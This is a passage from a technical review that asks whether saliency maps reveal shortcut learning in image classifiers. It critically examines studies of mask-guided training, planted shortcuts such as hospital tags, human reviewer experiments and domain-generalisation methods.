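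| Training | Site shift: AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | View shift: AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
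| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

On the view shift, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its integrated-gradients IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The paper's table shows ActDiff's IoU falling for all three saliency methods, although one sentence in the text mentions a slight rise. The region taken from each map is as large as the mask, so if the IoU is J, the fraction of the region inside the mask is 2J/(1 + J). For ActDiff, that fraction fell from about 10% to 4%. GradMask had the highest IoU with input gradients and tied for the highest with the other two saliency methods, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing.

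The evidence from the site shift is more mixed. ActDiff and GradMask raised both AUC and IoU. Masked had the highest AUC, 0.77, but its input-gradient IoU hardly changed, and its average map emphasised the shoulders even more than the ordinary network's did. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation between AUC and integrated-gradients IoU is about 0.5 for the site shift and −0.1 for the view shift, but six points are too few to distinguish either value from zero. The gains on the site shift are also small, and ActDiff's improvement of 0.03 is less than the standard deviation between ordinary runs (0.05).

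Viviano and colleagues also plotted the individual networks and concluded that the positive correlation in the synthetic data was absent in the real data. They then averaged the saliency maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The two averages clearly differed for the synthetic images, but they saw no obvious pattern for the X-rays.

### Ordinary networks with and without the shortcut

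One comparison in the same paper gives saliency maps some support. The researchers also built versions of both X-ray tasks in which the nuisance had no link with the disease. Ordinary networks trained and tested on these versions had higher AUCs than those trained with the shortcut, at 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. Their input-gradient IoU was also higher, at 0.48 instead of 0.40 for hearts and 0.17 instead of 0.10 for pneumonia. Both IoU gaps are more than twice the standard deviation between runs, so among ordinary networks, IoU would separate most of those trained with the shortcut from most of those trained without it. However, some of the difference may come from the test images, because the two versions had different mixes of sites or views within each class.

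This signal fails when training uses masks. Under the view shift, GradMask had the same IoU as ordinary networks that never had the shortcut (0.17) but a lower AUC (0.49 versus 0.76). Under the site shift, ActDiff had a higher IoU than the ordinary shortcut-free networks (0.62 versus 0.48) but a lower AUC (0.73 versus 0.93). Both would have passed an IoU threshold chosen from ordinary networks.

The saliency map could also improve with accuracy barely changing. For enlarged hearts without the shortcut, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. For pneumonia without the shortcut, none of the five methods improved the AUC, and Masked lowered it from 0.76 to 0.50.

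### What raised the AUC

ActDiff is the paper's main example of good generalisation with bad saliency maps, so it matters what produced its AUC of 0.68. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for ActDiff's settings and allowed much smaller penalty weights. On the view shift, the new search selected a weight (λ) of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that the penalty is strong even at tiny weights because the boxes are small. It seems more likely that the penalty did almost nothing and that something else raised the AUC.

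One possible explanation is the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than for the ordinary network. Another is the validation data, in which the link between view and pneumonia had already reversed. The researchers kept the version of each network that scored best on these data, which could favour a version that happened to associate pneumonia with the view most common among pneumonia cases in the test set. The scores fit that explanation. With a negligible λ, the AUC was 0.71 under the reversed link but only 0.61 for networks trained and tested without any link. If the networks had ignored the view, the two scores should have been similar, apart from differences between the test sets.

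A further appendix gives results for validation data with the same skew as the training data, which is the usual situation for a developer. With λ set to 1 and five seeds, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the view shift, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and no method exceeded 0.43. But Masked and GradMask still helped on the site shift, scoring 0.78 and 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ on data from a different environment.

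These details weaken the paper's case from ActDiff more than its case from GradMask. ActDiff's networks may have ranked the test patients well for reasons unrelated to the masks, or even by using the view in the opposite direction. In that case, their poor maps would not be misleading. GradMask's result is harder to explain away, because it combined the best maps with an AUC at chance even though the researchers had chosen its settings to do well on the reversed data. The RRR results are weak evidence either way. On both X-ray shifts, the search selected the smallest penalty weight in its range, 0.0001, so the penalty may hardly have affected training.

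### Shortcuts inside the mask

Viviano and colleagues do not rule out a stronger relationship elsewhere, because their samples were small, their shifts were large and their real data were all medical. They also point out that none of the methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the mask. A network can also learn patterns inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which may be why the maps still highlighted areas outside the mask after mask-guided training.

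Differences between hospitals can create shortcuts inside the mask. Zech and colleagues divided the maps of a network trained to identify the hospital into 49 regions and found that, in an average NIH X-ray, about 36 of them were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence. A circular mask removes the corners, including the metal token, but leaves most of the picture. The view is also visible throughout an X-ray. For instance, the heart looks larger when the rays pass from front to back, because it is then farther from the detector.

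Another disease can also act as a shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. The researchers used the edited X-rays to train a classifier to confuse findings less. This largely worked, but the classifier still predicted pneumonia too often on X-rays with an added lung mass. As with the tint classifier, a saliency map that highlighted the right region would not reveal the mistake.

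The paper does not report how much of the picture the masks cover, so it is also unclear whether the maps in the table match the masks better than chance. By the formula given earlier, the chance IoU is 0.05 for a box that covers about 10% of the picture and 0.33 for a circle that covers half of it. A circle that touched all four edges would cover 79%, and its chance IoU would be 0.65, higher than every IoU in the table. The chance level matters for a claim that a particular network "looks at the right place", but not for comparisons between methods on the same pictures.

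### Object masks and new domains

Several studies of photographs report that guiding a network towards the object does improve its accuracy in new domains. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 photographs with outlined objects. On every fifth pass through the data, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each photograph and checked whether its peak fell on the object. If it did, they kept the activations wherever the map was positive and zeroed the rest; otherwise, they kept only the activations on the object.

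They then tested the network on six kinds of picture not seen in training: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. Accuracy rose on all six, by an average of 2.56% in relative terms. Average accuracy was about 51%, so the gain was a little over one percentage point. Accuracy on new photographs of the original kind barely changed (62.0% compared with 61.9%), but the map peaked on the object in more of them. When crowd workers compared the two networks' maps for 1,321 pictures, they preferred the guided network's map 67% of the time.

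*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALIGN, a method that needs no human outlines. ALIGN trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker learns to mark a small, smooth region so that the classifier is confident of the right label when given only that region, but not when given only the rest of the image. The classifier also learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask.

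ALIGN was trained on each of four photograph collections in turn and tested on the other three. It was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations but less accurate than ordinary training in the other 4. When tested on Caltech101, it scored 96.6% after training on LabelMe, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training, but 65.8% after training on SUN09, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training. Averaged over all 12 combinations, ALIGN scored 65.9% and ordinary training 64.6%.

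Because ALIGN's masks are learned, it is a weak test of whether a match with the *right* region matters. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, the grass keeps it confident, and a masker trained on that confidence could mark the grass. Hong and colleagues support their method with a proof that a classifier that ignores the background changes less across domains, but the proof assumes that only the background changes, so it does not cover a nuisance on the object.

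The comparison of different masks also raises doubts about what produced the gains. Masks from a general-purpose segmentation model lowered accuracy on new pictures from all four training collections, compared with no mask guidance. On one collection, VOC2007, using the brightness of each pixel as the mask gave 86.90% accuracy, almost the same as the 86.91% with learned masks. Brightness did worse on the other three collections, so the content of the mask probably has some effect, but a gain from mask guidance does not prove that the network learned to use the object.

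Neither study contradicts Viviano and colleagues, because both compare average accuracy with and without a training method, which tests a different claim. A method can improve maps and accuracy on average even if, among the networks it produces, those with better maps are no more accurate. On the site shift, GradMask improved both averages, but Masked was more accurate still, with maps hardly closer to the mask than those of ordinary networks. The shifts also differ in kind, since going from photographs to sketches changes the style of the whole picture, whereas the X-ray tasks reversed a specific correlation. To find out whether overlap can be used to judge a network, researchers have to measure overlap and accuracy for many networks under the same shift.

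Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, did this for photographs, using ImageNet pictures grouped into nine classes, the Waterbirds dataset, and pictures from wildlife cameras. They trained some networks with a penalty on saliency outside the object, similar to GradMask, and others on edited pictures. For some edits they altered the background. For others they painted over the object and trained the network with the information that the original label no longer applied. They scored each network's saliency maps from 0 to 100 by how well the pixel scores picked out the object.

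Networks with better overlap tended to perform better when the backgrounds were misleading or the camera locations were new, but the relationship was loose. Differences in overlap accounted for 40% of the variation in performance between networks on the ImageNet pictures, 16% on the wildlife pictures and 8% on Waterbirds. For Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds, a strong saliency penalty raised the overlap score from 48.8 to 57.7, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.4%. Training with painted-over birds barely changed the overlap, at 48.4, but raised accuracy to 85.6%.

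Chang and colleagues also measured reliance on the background directly. They took the ImageNet objects, replaced each background with one from a different class, and recorded how much the predicted probability of that other class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points for ordinary networks, 9.2 for networks trained with shuffled backgrounds, and 7.4 for networks trained with painted-over objects. The overlap scores on the same pictures were, in the same order, 58.2, 61.6 and 58.7. The networks trained with shuffled backgrounds had the best maps of the three, but they were more sensitive to the background than the networks trained with painted-over objects, whose maps were barely better than those from ordinary training.

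## Whether reviewers can find hidden shortcuts from saliency maps

Chang and colleagues could measure reliance on the background because they already suspected it. A reviewer who receives a finished model may have no such suspicion. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to check a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. The researchers tested whether saliency maps or two other kinds of explanation would reveal the problem.

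### Planting a shortcut

They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming ten breeds of dog. In each task, they altered the training pictures of a single class by adding a small tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the pre-puberty class, so a network could recognise that class from the tag alone.

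To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they computed a spurious score. For a shortcut c planted in class j, this is

SC(c, j) = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

where f(x) is the predicted class and x + c is the picture with the shortcut added. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to pre-puberty. The score is then 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the alterations, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three alterations. The study therefore compares extremes. The watermark networks of Clark and colleagues, which also used the animal, were probably less dependent on their shortcut.

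The spurious score measures a model's reliance on a shortcut directly, without a saliency map. But testers can compute it only for shortcuts someone has thought of.

### Three measures

E_s and E_n are the saliency maps of a shortcut model and a normal model. Let x be an ordinary picture, x⁺ the same picture with the shortcut added, and g an ideal map that is bright only on the shortcut. S is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two maps.

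- Detection when the shortcut is known: K-SSD = S(E_s(x⁺), g). A high value means that the shortcut model's map highlights the shortcut.
- Cause for concern when it is unknown: CCM = S(E_s(x), E_n(x)). A high value means that, on ordinary pictures, the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's, so a reviewer would have no reason to worry.
- False alarm: FAM = S(E_n(x⁺), E_s(x⁺)). A high value means that the two models' maps look alike when the shortcut is in the picture. A variant, FAM-GT = S(E_n(x⁺), g), measures how well the *normal* model's map matches the shortcut.

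As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods. Each cell below lists the results for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
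| Tag, CCM | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.71 |
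| Blur, FAM | 0.48, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.73 |

The saliency maps do fairly well at revealing a known tag, and guided backpropagation does best. The researchers report similar results for the stripes. For blur, K-SSD never exceeds 0.35.

A saliency map helps a reviewer detect a shortcut only if it matches the tag better when the network uses the tag than when it does not. The difference between K-SSD and the false-alarm score, FAM-GT, measures this. With integrated gradients on the hand X-rays, the difference is 0.67 − 0.46 = 0.21, the largest in the table. With SmoothGrad on the knees it is 0.01. With the plain gradient on the dogs it is −0.05, so the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that relied on it. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, as a bright watermark was in the cat and dog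 images.

Some of the false alarms may come from the similarity score. SSIM averages over windows, and two black windows match perfectly. If a tag covers 2% of the picture, the ideal map g is black almost everywhere, so an entirely black saliency map would score above 0.9 against it. Adebayo and colleagues describe their maps for the hand X-rays as quite faint, and faintness would inflate the scores in the same way. A high FAM-GT therefore doesn't prove that the saliency map highlighted the tag. K-SSD has the same problem, so the difference between the two is more informative than either alone.

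The CCM figures need even more care. The researchers conclude that the maps don't help detect an unknown shortcut. But for every method except guided backpropagation, CCM is between 0.22 and 0.42, which by their own guide is mostly weak similarity, so the shortcut model's maps did look different from the normal model's. However, there is no baseline to show whether that difference indicates a shortcut. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also have maps with a similarity of 0.37. The researchers could have checked this, since they trained five networks for each condition. Guided backpropagation's high values are easier to explain, since its maps also changed little in the 2018 randomisation tests.

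Even so, a low CCM would be of little use to the engineer. The engineer would need a normal model's maps to notice the difference, and the difference would not reveal a tag that is absent from the picture.

### Why ordinary pictures do not reveal the shortcut

If the tag is not in a picture, the saliency map of that picture has nothing to highlight. Take a network whose score for pre-puberty is

Y = h + 5 × max(0, t₁ + t₂ − 1)

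where h is the evidence from the hand, and t₁ and t₂ are two pixels in the corner. Both are 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is not. With the tag, the second term adds 5 to the score. The gradient on each corner pixel is 5, and integrated gradients with a black reference gives each of them 2.5.

Without the tag, the second term is zero and stays zero if either pixel changes slightly. The gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the corner a score of zero. The map is the same as for a normal network with Y = h, so CCM is 1, although the tag may decide the answer whenever it appears. Reviewers would not find the shortcut from these maps even if they looked at a thousand untagged X-rays.

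A purely linear network would be an exception, because its gradient map would show the weight on the corner in every picture. Real networks lie somewhere between these two cases. Learning the tag may also have changed how they use the hand, which could alter their maps of ordinary pictures, but a reviewer would have trouble tracing such a change to a tag.

To find a hidden shortcut from saliency maps, a reviewer has to see a picture that contains it. If the shortcut is a tag that appears in 1% of the available pictures, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one tagged picture, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the map must also explain the score of the class in which the shortcut was planted. A map for another class may not highlight the tag.

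One way around this is to search the training pictures, where the shortcut must have been. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* automates the search. It first scores how strongly each training picture influenced the prediction for a test picture, by comparing the directions in which the two pictures would push the network's weights. Then it computes the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels of the *training* picture. The resulting map shows which parts of each training picture mattered, and it can highlight a patch that the test picture does not contain, though a person still has to recognise the patch as a shortcut.

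### Why blur is harder to see than a tag

A tag is a small, sharp-edged object with nothing around it, so a reviewer can name it when a saliency map highlights it. Blur is harder to identify because it is a lack of fine detail across a large area. If the map highlights the background of a dog photograph, the network might be using the grass, the colour, the lighting or the blur. This is the same problem as with the tint classifier, except that the highlighted region is the background instead of the object. Blurred backgrounds are also common in photographs, so few people would find one suspicious.

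The saliency methods themselves may add to the difficulty, because those that tend to highlight edges have less to highlight once blur smooths the edges away. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation had the best K-SSD for the tag (0.81) and the worst for blur (0.13).

Comparing the two K-SSD scores is not entirely fair, though. Faint maps easily match the ideal map for a tag, which is mostly black, but few maps are bright over the whole background, as the ideal map for blur is. The paper also gives a second set of figures for the hand X-rays. In what appears to be the same comparison, blur has a similarity of 0.70 with the gradient and 0.92 with guided backpropagation, compared with 0.21 and 0.13 in the table above. The researchers' text follows the lower figures, but they do not explain the conflict, so the size of the gap between tag and blur is uncertain.

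Medical images can contain shortcuts that are even harder to find. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites work in which networks could predict a patient's race from several kinds of scan, although experts could see no sign of it. Reviewers cannot recognise such a signal by eye, even if the saliency map is accurate.

### Two hundred people rate a model

Similarity scores only approximate what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a model before, and 99 said they had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one that the model might rely on a shortcut.

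The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some with a shortcut. They saw the predictions alone or together with one of three explanations. The first was a SmoothGrad saliency map. The second was a set of concept scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as floppy ears. Someone first has to supply example pictures of the concept, and a linear classifier then finds its direction in the representation. The third explanation was a list of the training pictures with the most influence on the prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

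| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of the explanations people saw, only concept scores led them to reject the shortcut model, and only when they had been warned. This fits the other experiments, in which concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only if someone tested for them. Otherwise, the scores for the remaining concepts looked much like a normal model's.

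The saliency maps did seem to raise some doubt about the shortcut model, however. Among people who were not warned, its median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. The normal model's median stayed at 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the shortcut model. The warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating any further, though medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a larger study might find a difference that this one missed. Half the participants also lacked experience, which limits how well the result applies to professional reviewers.

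### When saliency maps do help

There are also well-known successes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. Participants first saw ten predictions and said whether they trusted the model. They then saw explanations of the same predictions, and their trust fell. But the snow was easy to see in the pictures, and the classifier had only two classes.

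Adebayo and colleagues accept that saliency maps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, if the image contains it. The false-alarm figures suggest that the map for a network without the shortcut should also not highlight the same area. DeGrave and colleagues went beyond maps by swapping the side markers in their X-rays and measuring the effect on the output.

Saliency maps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody suspected, such as the photographer's watermark on the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues had an advantage over the engineer, because many of their pictures contained the watermark. Their clustering method also reduces the number of maps that a person has to inspect. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that someone still has to decide whether each unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or legitimate behaviour. *RoentMod* raises a similar objection to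 saliency maps of X-rays, which is that experts have to go through large sets of them by hand.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes to shorten this work with tables. Another model divides each picture into named parts, such as the eyes of a Chihuahua, and the method uses the saliency maps to measure how much each part influences the classifier. The table can show that a classifier relies on backgrounds or watermarks across many pictures, but it can only list parts that the other model has separated and named. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their own pictures, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

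*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) offers more systematic evidence in favour of the maps. It uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. A network that learns to detect blond hair can use gender as a shortcut and so rely on the face. The researchers marked the hair and face in each portrait with a segmentation model, kept the parts of the Grad-CAM map that scored at least 0.7, and measured their overlap with each region as IoU. In bias-conflicting cases, where the usual link between gender and hair colour does not hold, the map overlapped significantly more with the face.

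We would expect this result if the network used the face and the map showed it. But the experiment didn't include a network without the shortcut, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from it. Other differences between the groups could also affect the overlap. For example, blond men, one of the conflicting groups, tend to have shorter hair, so their faces fill more of the portrait. The researchers were also able to sort the pictures into conflicting and matching cases only because they already knew the shortcut.

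Their second experiment did not require this knowledge. Several existing tools search for groups of pictures on which a classifier fails, using its errors and a model that connects pictures with text. Marani and colleagues masked each picture to leave mainly what the Grad-CAM map had highlighted, then ran these tools. They measured what share of the top ten pictures in each discovered group belonged to a conflicting group. For Bias-to-Text, masking raised this share from 64% to 70% on CelebA and from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds. For DOMINO, it rose from 87% to 90% on CelebA and from 90% to 92% on Waterbirds. A third tool already scored 100% on both datasets.

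The maps almost always improved results slightly, so they seem to contain some information about unknown shortcuts. Most of the improvement, however, came from the labelled errors that reviewers already had, and the pictures had to include cases where the shortcut failed. Marani and colleagues also say that their method cannot find shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as a change in brightness from a different scanner.

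### What later studies with people add

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, come closest to repeating the test. They trained three face-recognition networks on synthetic faces. One was trained on balanced data, one on data that showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and one on data that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people compared the networks' LRP maps in 32 trials each. When the fair network was paired with the one biased on dark-skinned faces, 52.8% of choices favoured the fair one, which is close to guessing. When it was paired with the one biased on light-skinned faces, 58.1% favoured the *biased* one. The reported p-value for that second result is 0.005, but the binomial test behind it treats all choices as independent even though each person made many. It is therefore safer to conclude that the maps did not help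 than that they misled people. The bias was also hard to see, because it concerned which poses were in the training data and did not correspond to any visible mark in the picture.

Two other recent studies tested explanations on people but did not plant a shortcut, so good ratings in them don't show whether reviewers can find one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to guess a network's answer from an explanation and to choose their preferred explanation. They guessed correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with the new method, yet preferred the new method in 60.1% of trials. Trust may even be the wrong goal. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), people tend to infer that a model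 is correct when its map highlights informative areas, and they cannot always tell from a map whether the model used the object or a caption.

Reviewers may not recognize a shortcut even when the saliency map highlights it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, did not help them recover the lost accuracy. These clinicians were diagnosing patients, and someone auditing a model might have paid more attention to the maps. Still, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, found only limited or inconclusive evidence that heatmaps improve diagnosis or reduce blind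 reliance on the model, although they increased clinicians' trust and sense of understanding.

A simple aid may help people understand a classifier as well as an elaborate explanation does. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which attributes a classifier used. People who only compared pictures with the classifier's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations, and about as well as those who saw altered versions of the pictures. The study did not include saliency maps, but a test of them should also include a group that sees only pictures and predictions.

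Saliency maps remain poor at revealing individual errors even when a calculation replaces the human reviewer. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by the share of its importance that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the picture that the chest covered. If plausible maps went with correct answers, this score should separate true findings from false ones. For the convolutional network, the score's AUC was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better in all three cases, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

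Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the detector on NIH data, where, at a given level of confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong answers than with correct ones. In Hanoi this relationship was reversed, so a reviewer who had learned from the NIH data which maps to distrust would have distrusted the wrong ones there.

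## Models whose maps sit on the object while predictions follow the background

Papers that propose a training method for new domains often print saliency maps next to their accuracy tables. The maps highlight the object under the new method and the surroundings under ordinary training, and the papers offer this difference as the reason for the better accuracy. One such paper, from May 2026, reports enough other measurements to check how much its maps add.

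### Two classifiers that must not share a map

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two ResNet-50 networks side by side. One predicts the label, such as the breed of a dog, and the other predicts the nuisance, such as the background. For each training picture, they compute a Grad-CAM map from each network, rescale both maps to run from 0 to 1, and measure how similar they are with a score S. Both networks then learn to reduce

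L_label + λ_c L_nuisance + λ_sim S(map_label, map_nuisance)

where the first two terms are the networks' prediction errors and the λs are weights. The idea is that if the label network can't use the pixels that reveal the background, it has to find features of its own. The method needs a background label for every training picture, but no masks.

Keeping the two networks' maps apart does not ensure that the label network uses the object. Suppose that a dog covers 9 cells of a 7 × 7 map and jungle covers the other 40. The label network could recognise the jungle from 20 cells on the left, and the nuisance network could recognise it from 20 cells on the right. The maps would not overlap, even though both networks would be using the background.

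The hardest test used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures. In training, each breed appears on two backgrounds, and in testing the pairings change. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs, and the last column shows the distance between domains. DANN is an older method that trains the representation so that a classifier can't tell the domains apart.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Distance between domains |
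|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% ± 2.4 | 54.9% ± 2.5 | 19.12 |
| DANN | 76.8% ± 4.8 | 55.4% ± 9.3 | 3.60 |
| eX2L | 82.2% ± 3.9 | 66.3% ± 8.7 | 2.79 |

eX2L's 11-point gain in the worst group is large but uncertain, because its runs varied a lot and the table shows the best of five versions, each with a different similarity score S. The other four scored 64.3%, 54.1%, 46.1% and 38.0%, the last three of which are worse than ordinary training. With the larger ConvNeXt-Base network, eX2L's lead over Group DRO shrank from 12 points to 3.

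On the other benchmarks, the effect of the maps is hard to separate from the effect of sampling. eX2L draws every combination of label and nuisance equally often, which already breaks the link between them. In a preliminary comparison on Waterbirds, the version in the table had a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% with this balanced sampling and 53.4% with random sampling. On coloured digits, the figures were 66.4% and 5.4%. Medina and colleagues do not report results for ordinary training with balanced sampling. Group DRO, which used balanced sampling, reached 86.0% on Waterbirds in the final test, compared with 87.5% for eX2L. On celebrity portraits, Group DRO and the best versions of eX2L tied at 84.1%.

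The coloured digits also raise a doubt about the explanation, because keeping two maps apart can't separate a digit's colour from its shape. The good score on that benchmark probably comes mostly from the sampling.

### Accuracy, pictures and distance

Medina and colleagues say their Grad-CAM pictures confirm where the gain comes from. The label network's map lies on a dog's ears or the edges of a digit, while the baselines' maps spread over the surroundings. But eX2L trains its two networks to have different maps, so different maps mainly show that the training worked. The paper also gives no scores for how well the maps match the object across a test set. The pictures do make it less likely, at least in the examples shown, that both networks rely on different parts of the jungle background.

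The distance between domains at least measures the representation itself, but it is a linear version of the maximum mean discrepancy, so it compares only the average representation in each domain. It also shrinks when a network's activations are smaller, even if the representation is no more invariant.

The distance is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the table, DANN cut it from 19.12 to 3.60, but worst-group accuracy rose by only half a point. On Waterbirds, the distance between pictures with land and water backgrounds was 143.89 for ordinary training, 128.38 for Group DRO and 20.24 for eX2L. Group DRO's distance was close to that of ordinary training, but its worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training.

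The accuracy figures support the claim that eX2L performs better on new backgrounds. The claim that its representation is invariant rests on the distance, which supports only marginal invariance, and only for averages. The Grad-CAM pictures add little support to either claim.

### Adding one training term at a time

*TIDE*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, also presents saliency maps alongside accuracy in new domains, and its experiments come closer to isolating what the maps contribute. The network learns to name parts of an object, such as a beak or feathers, and to place a Grad-CAM map for each part on the right region. They trained it on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested it on three others, such as sketches and cartoons.

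With labels for the class and its parts, average accuracy in the new styles was 49.7%. Adding a term that aligned the maps with the marked regions raised it to 49.9%. Adding a second term, which acts on the representation, then raised it to 73.7%. This second term pulls the features inside a marked region towards those of the same part in an altered copy of the picture and away from those of other parts, so it trains for something close to pairwise invariance, one part at a time. The map term might have helped more if it had been added second, but on this evidence, better maps alone barely improved accuracy.

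The maps were still useful at test time. Agarwal and colleagues used them to pick out the features of each part, then compared those features with averages stored from training. If the features didn't match, they masked the highlighted area and ran the network again. This raised accuracy to 80.0%.

Accuracy under shift also covers only the shift tested. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the smallest group in the celebrity portraits, blond men, so that none wore glasses in training and all wore them in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original data and 59.8% on the changed data, so the first result did not establish that the model was robust to glasses. Their own method, which trains on slightly worsened versions of each representation, with larger changes for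 smaller groups, had a smaller drop, from 90.4% to 72.1%.

### Better maps from marked regions

In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (October 2026), Liang, Zheng and colleagues set out to improve Grad-CAM maps. They compare two ways of training with marked regions and test whether better maps protect against a shortcut.

The first adds a small layer, called a gate, which gives each position u in the last feature map H a weight between 0 and 1:

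M_u = σ(v·H_u + b)

Here v and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into that range. The classifier uses the weighted features M_u H_u, and training pushes the weights towards 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. The researchers compute the Grad-CAM map from H, before the gate, so the map is never a training target. The second method, CAM-BCE, trains a map directly by pushing the weighted sum of feature maps for the true class towards the marked region.

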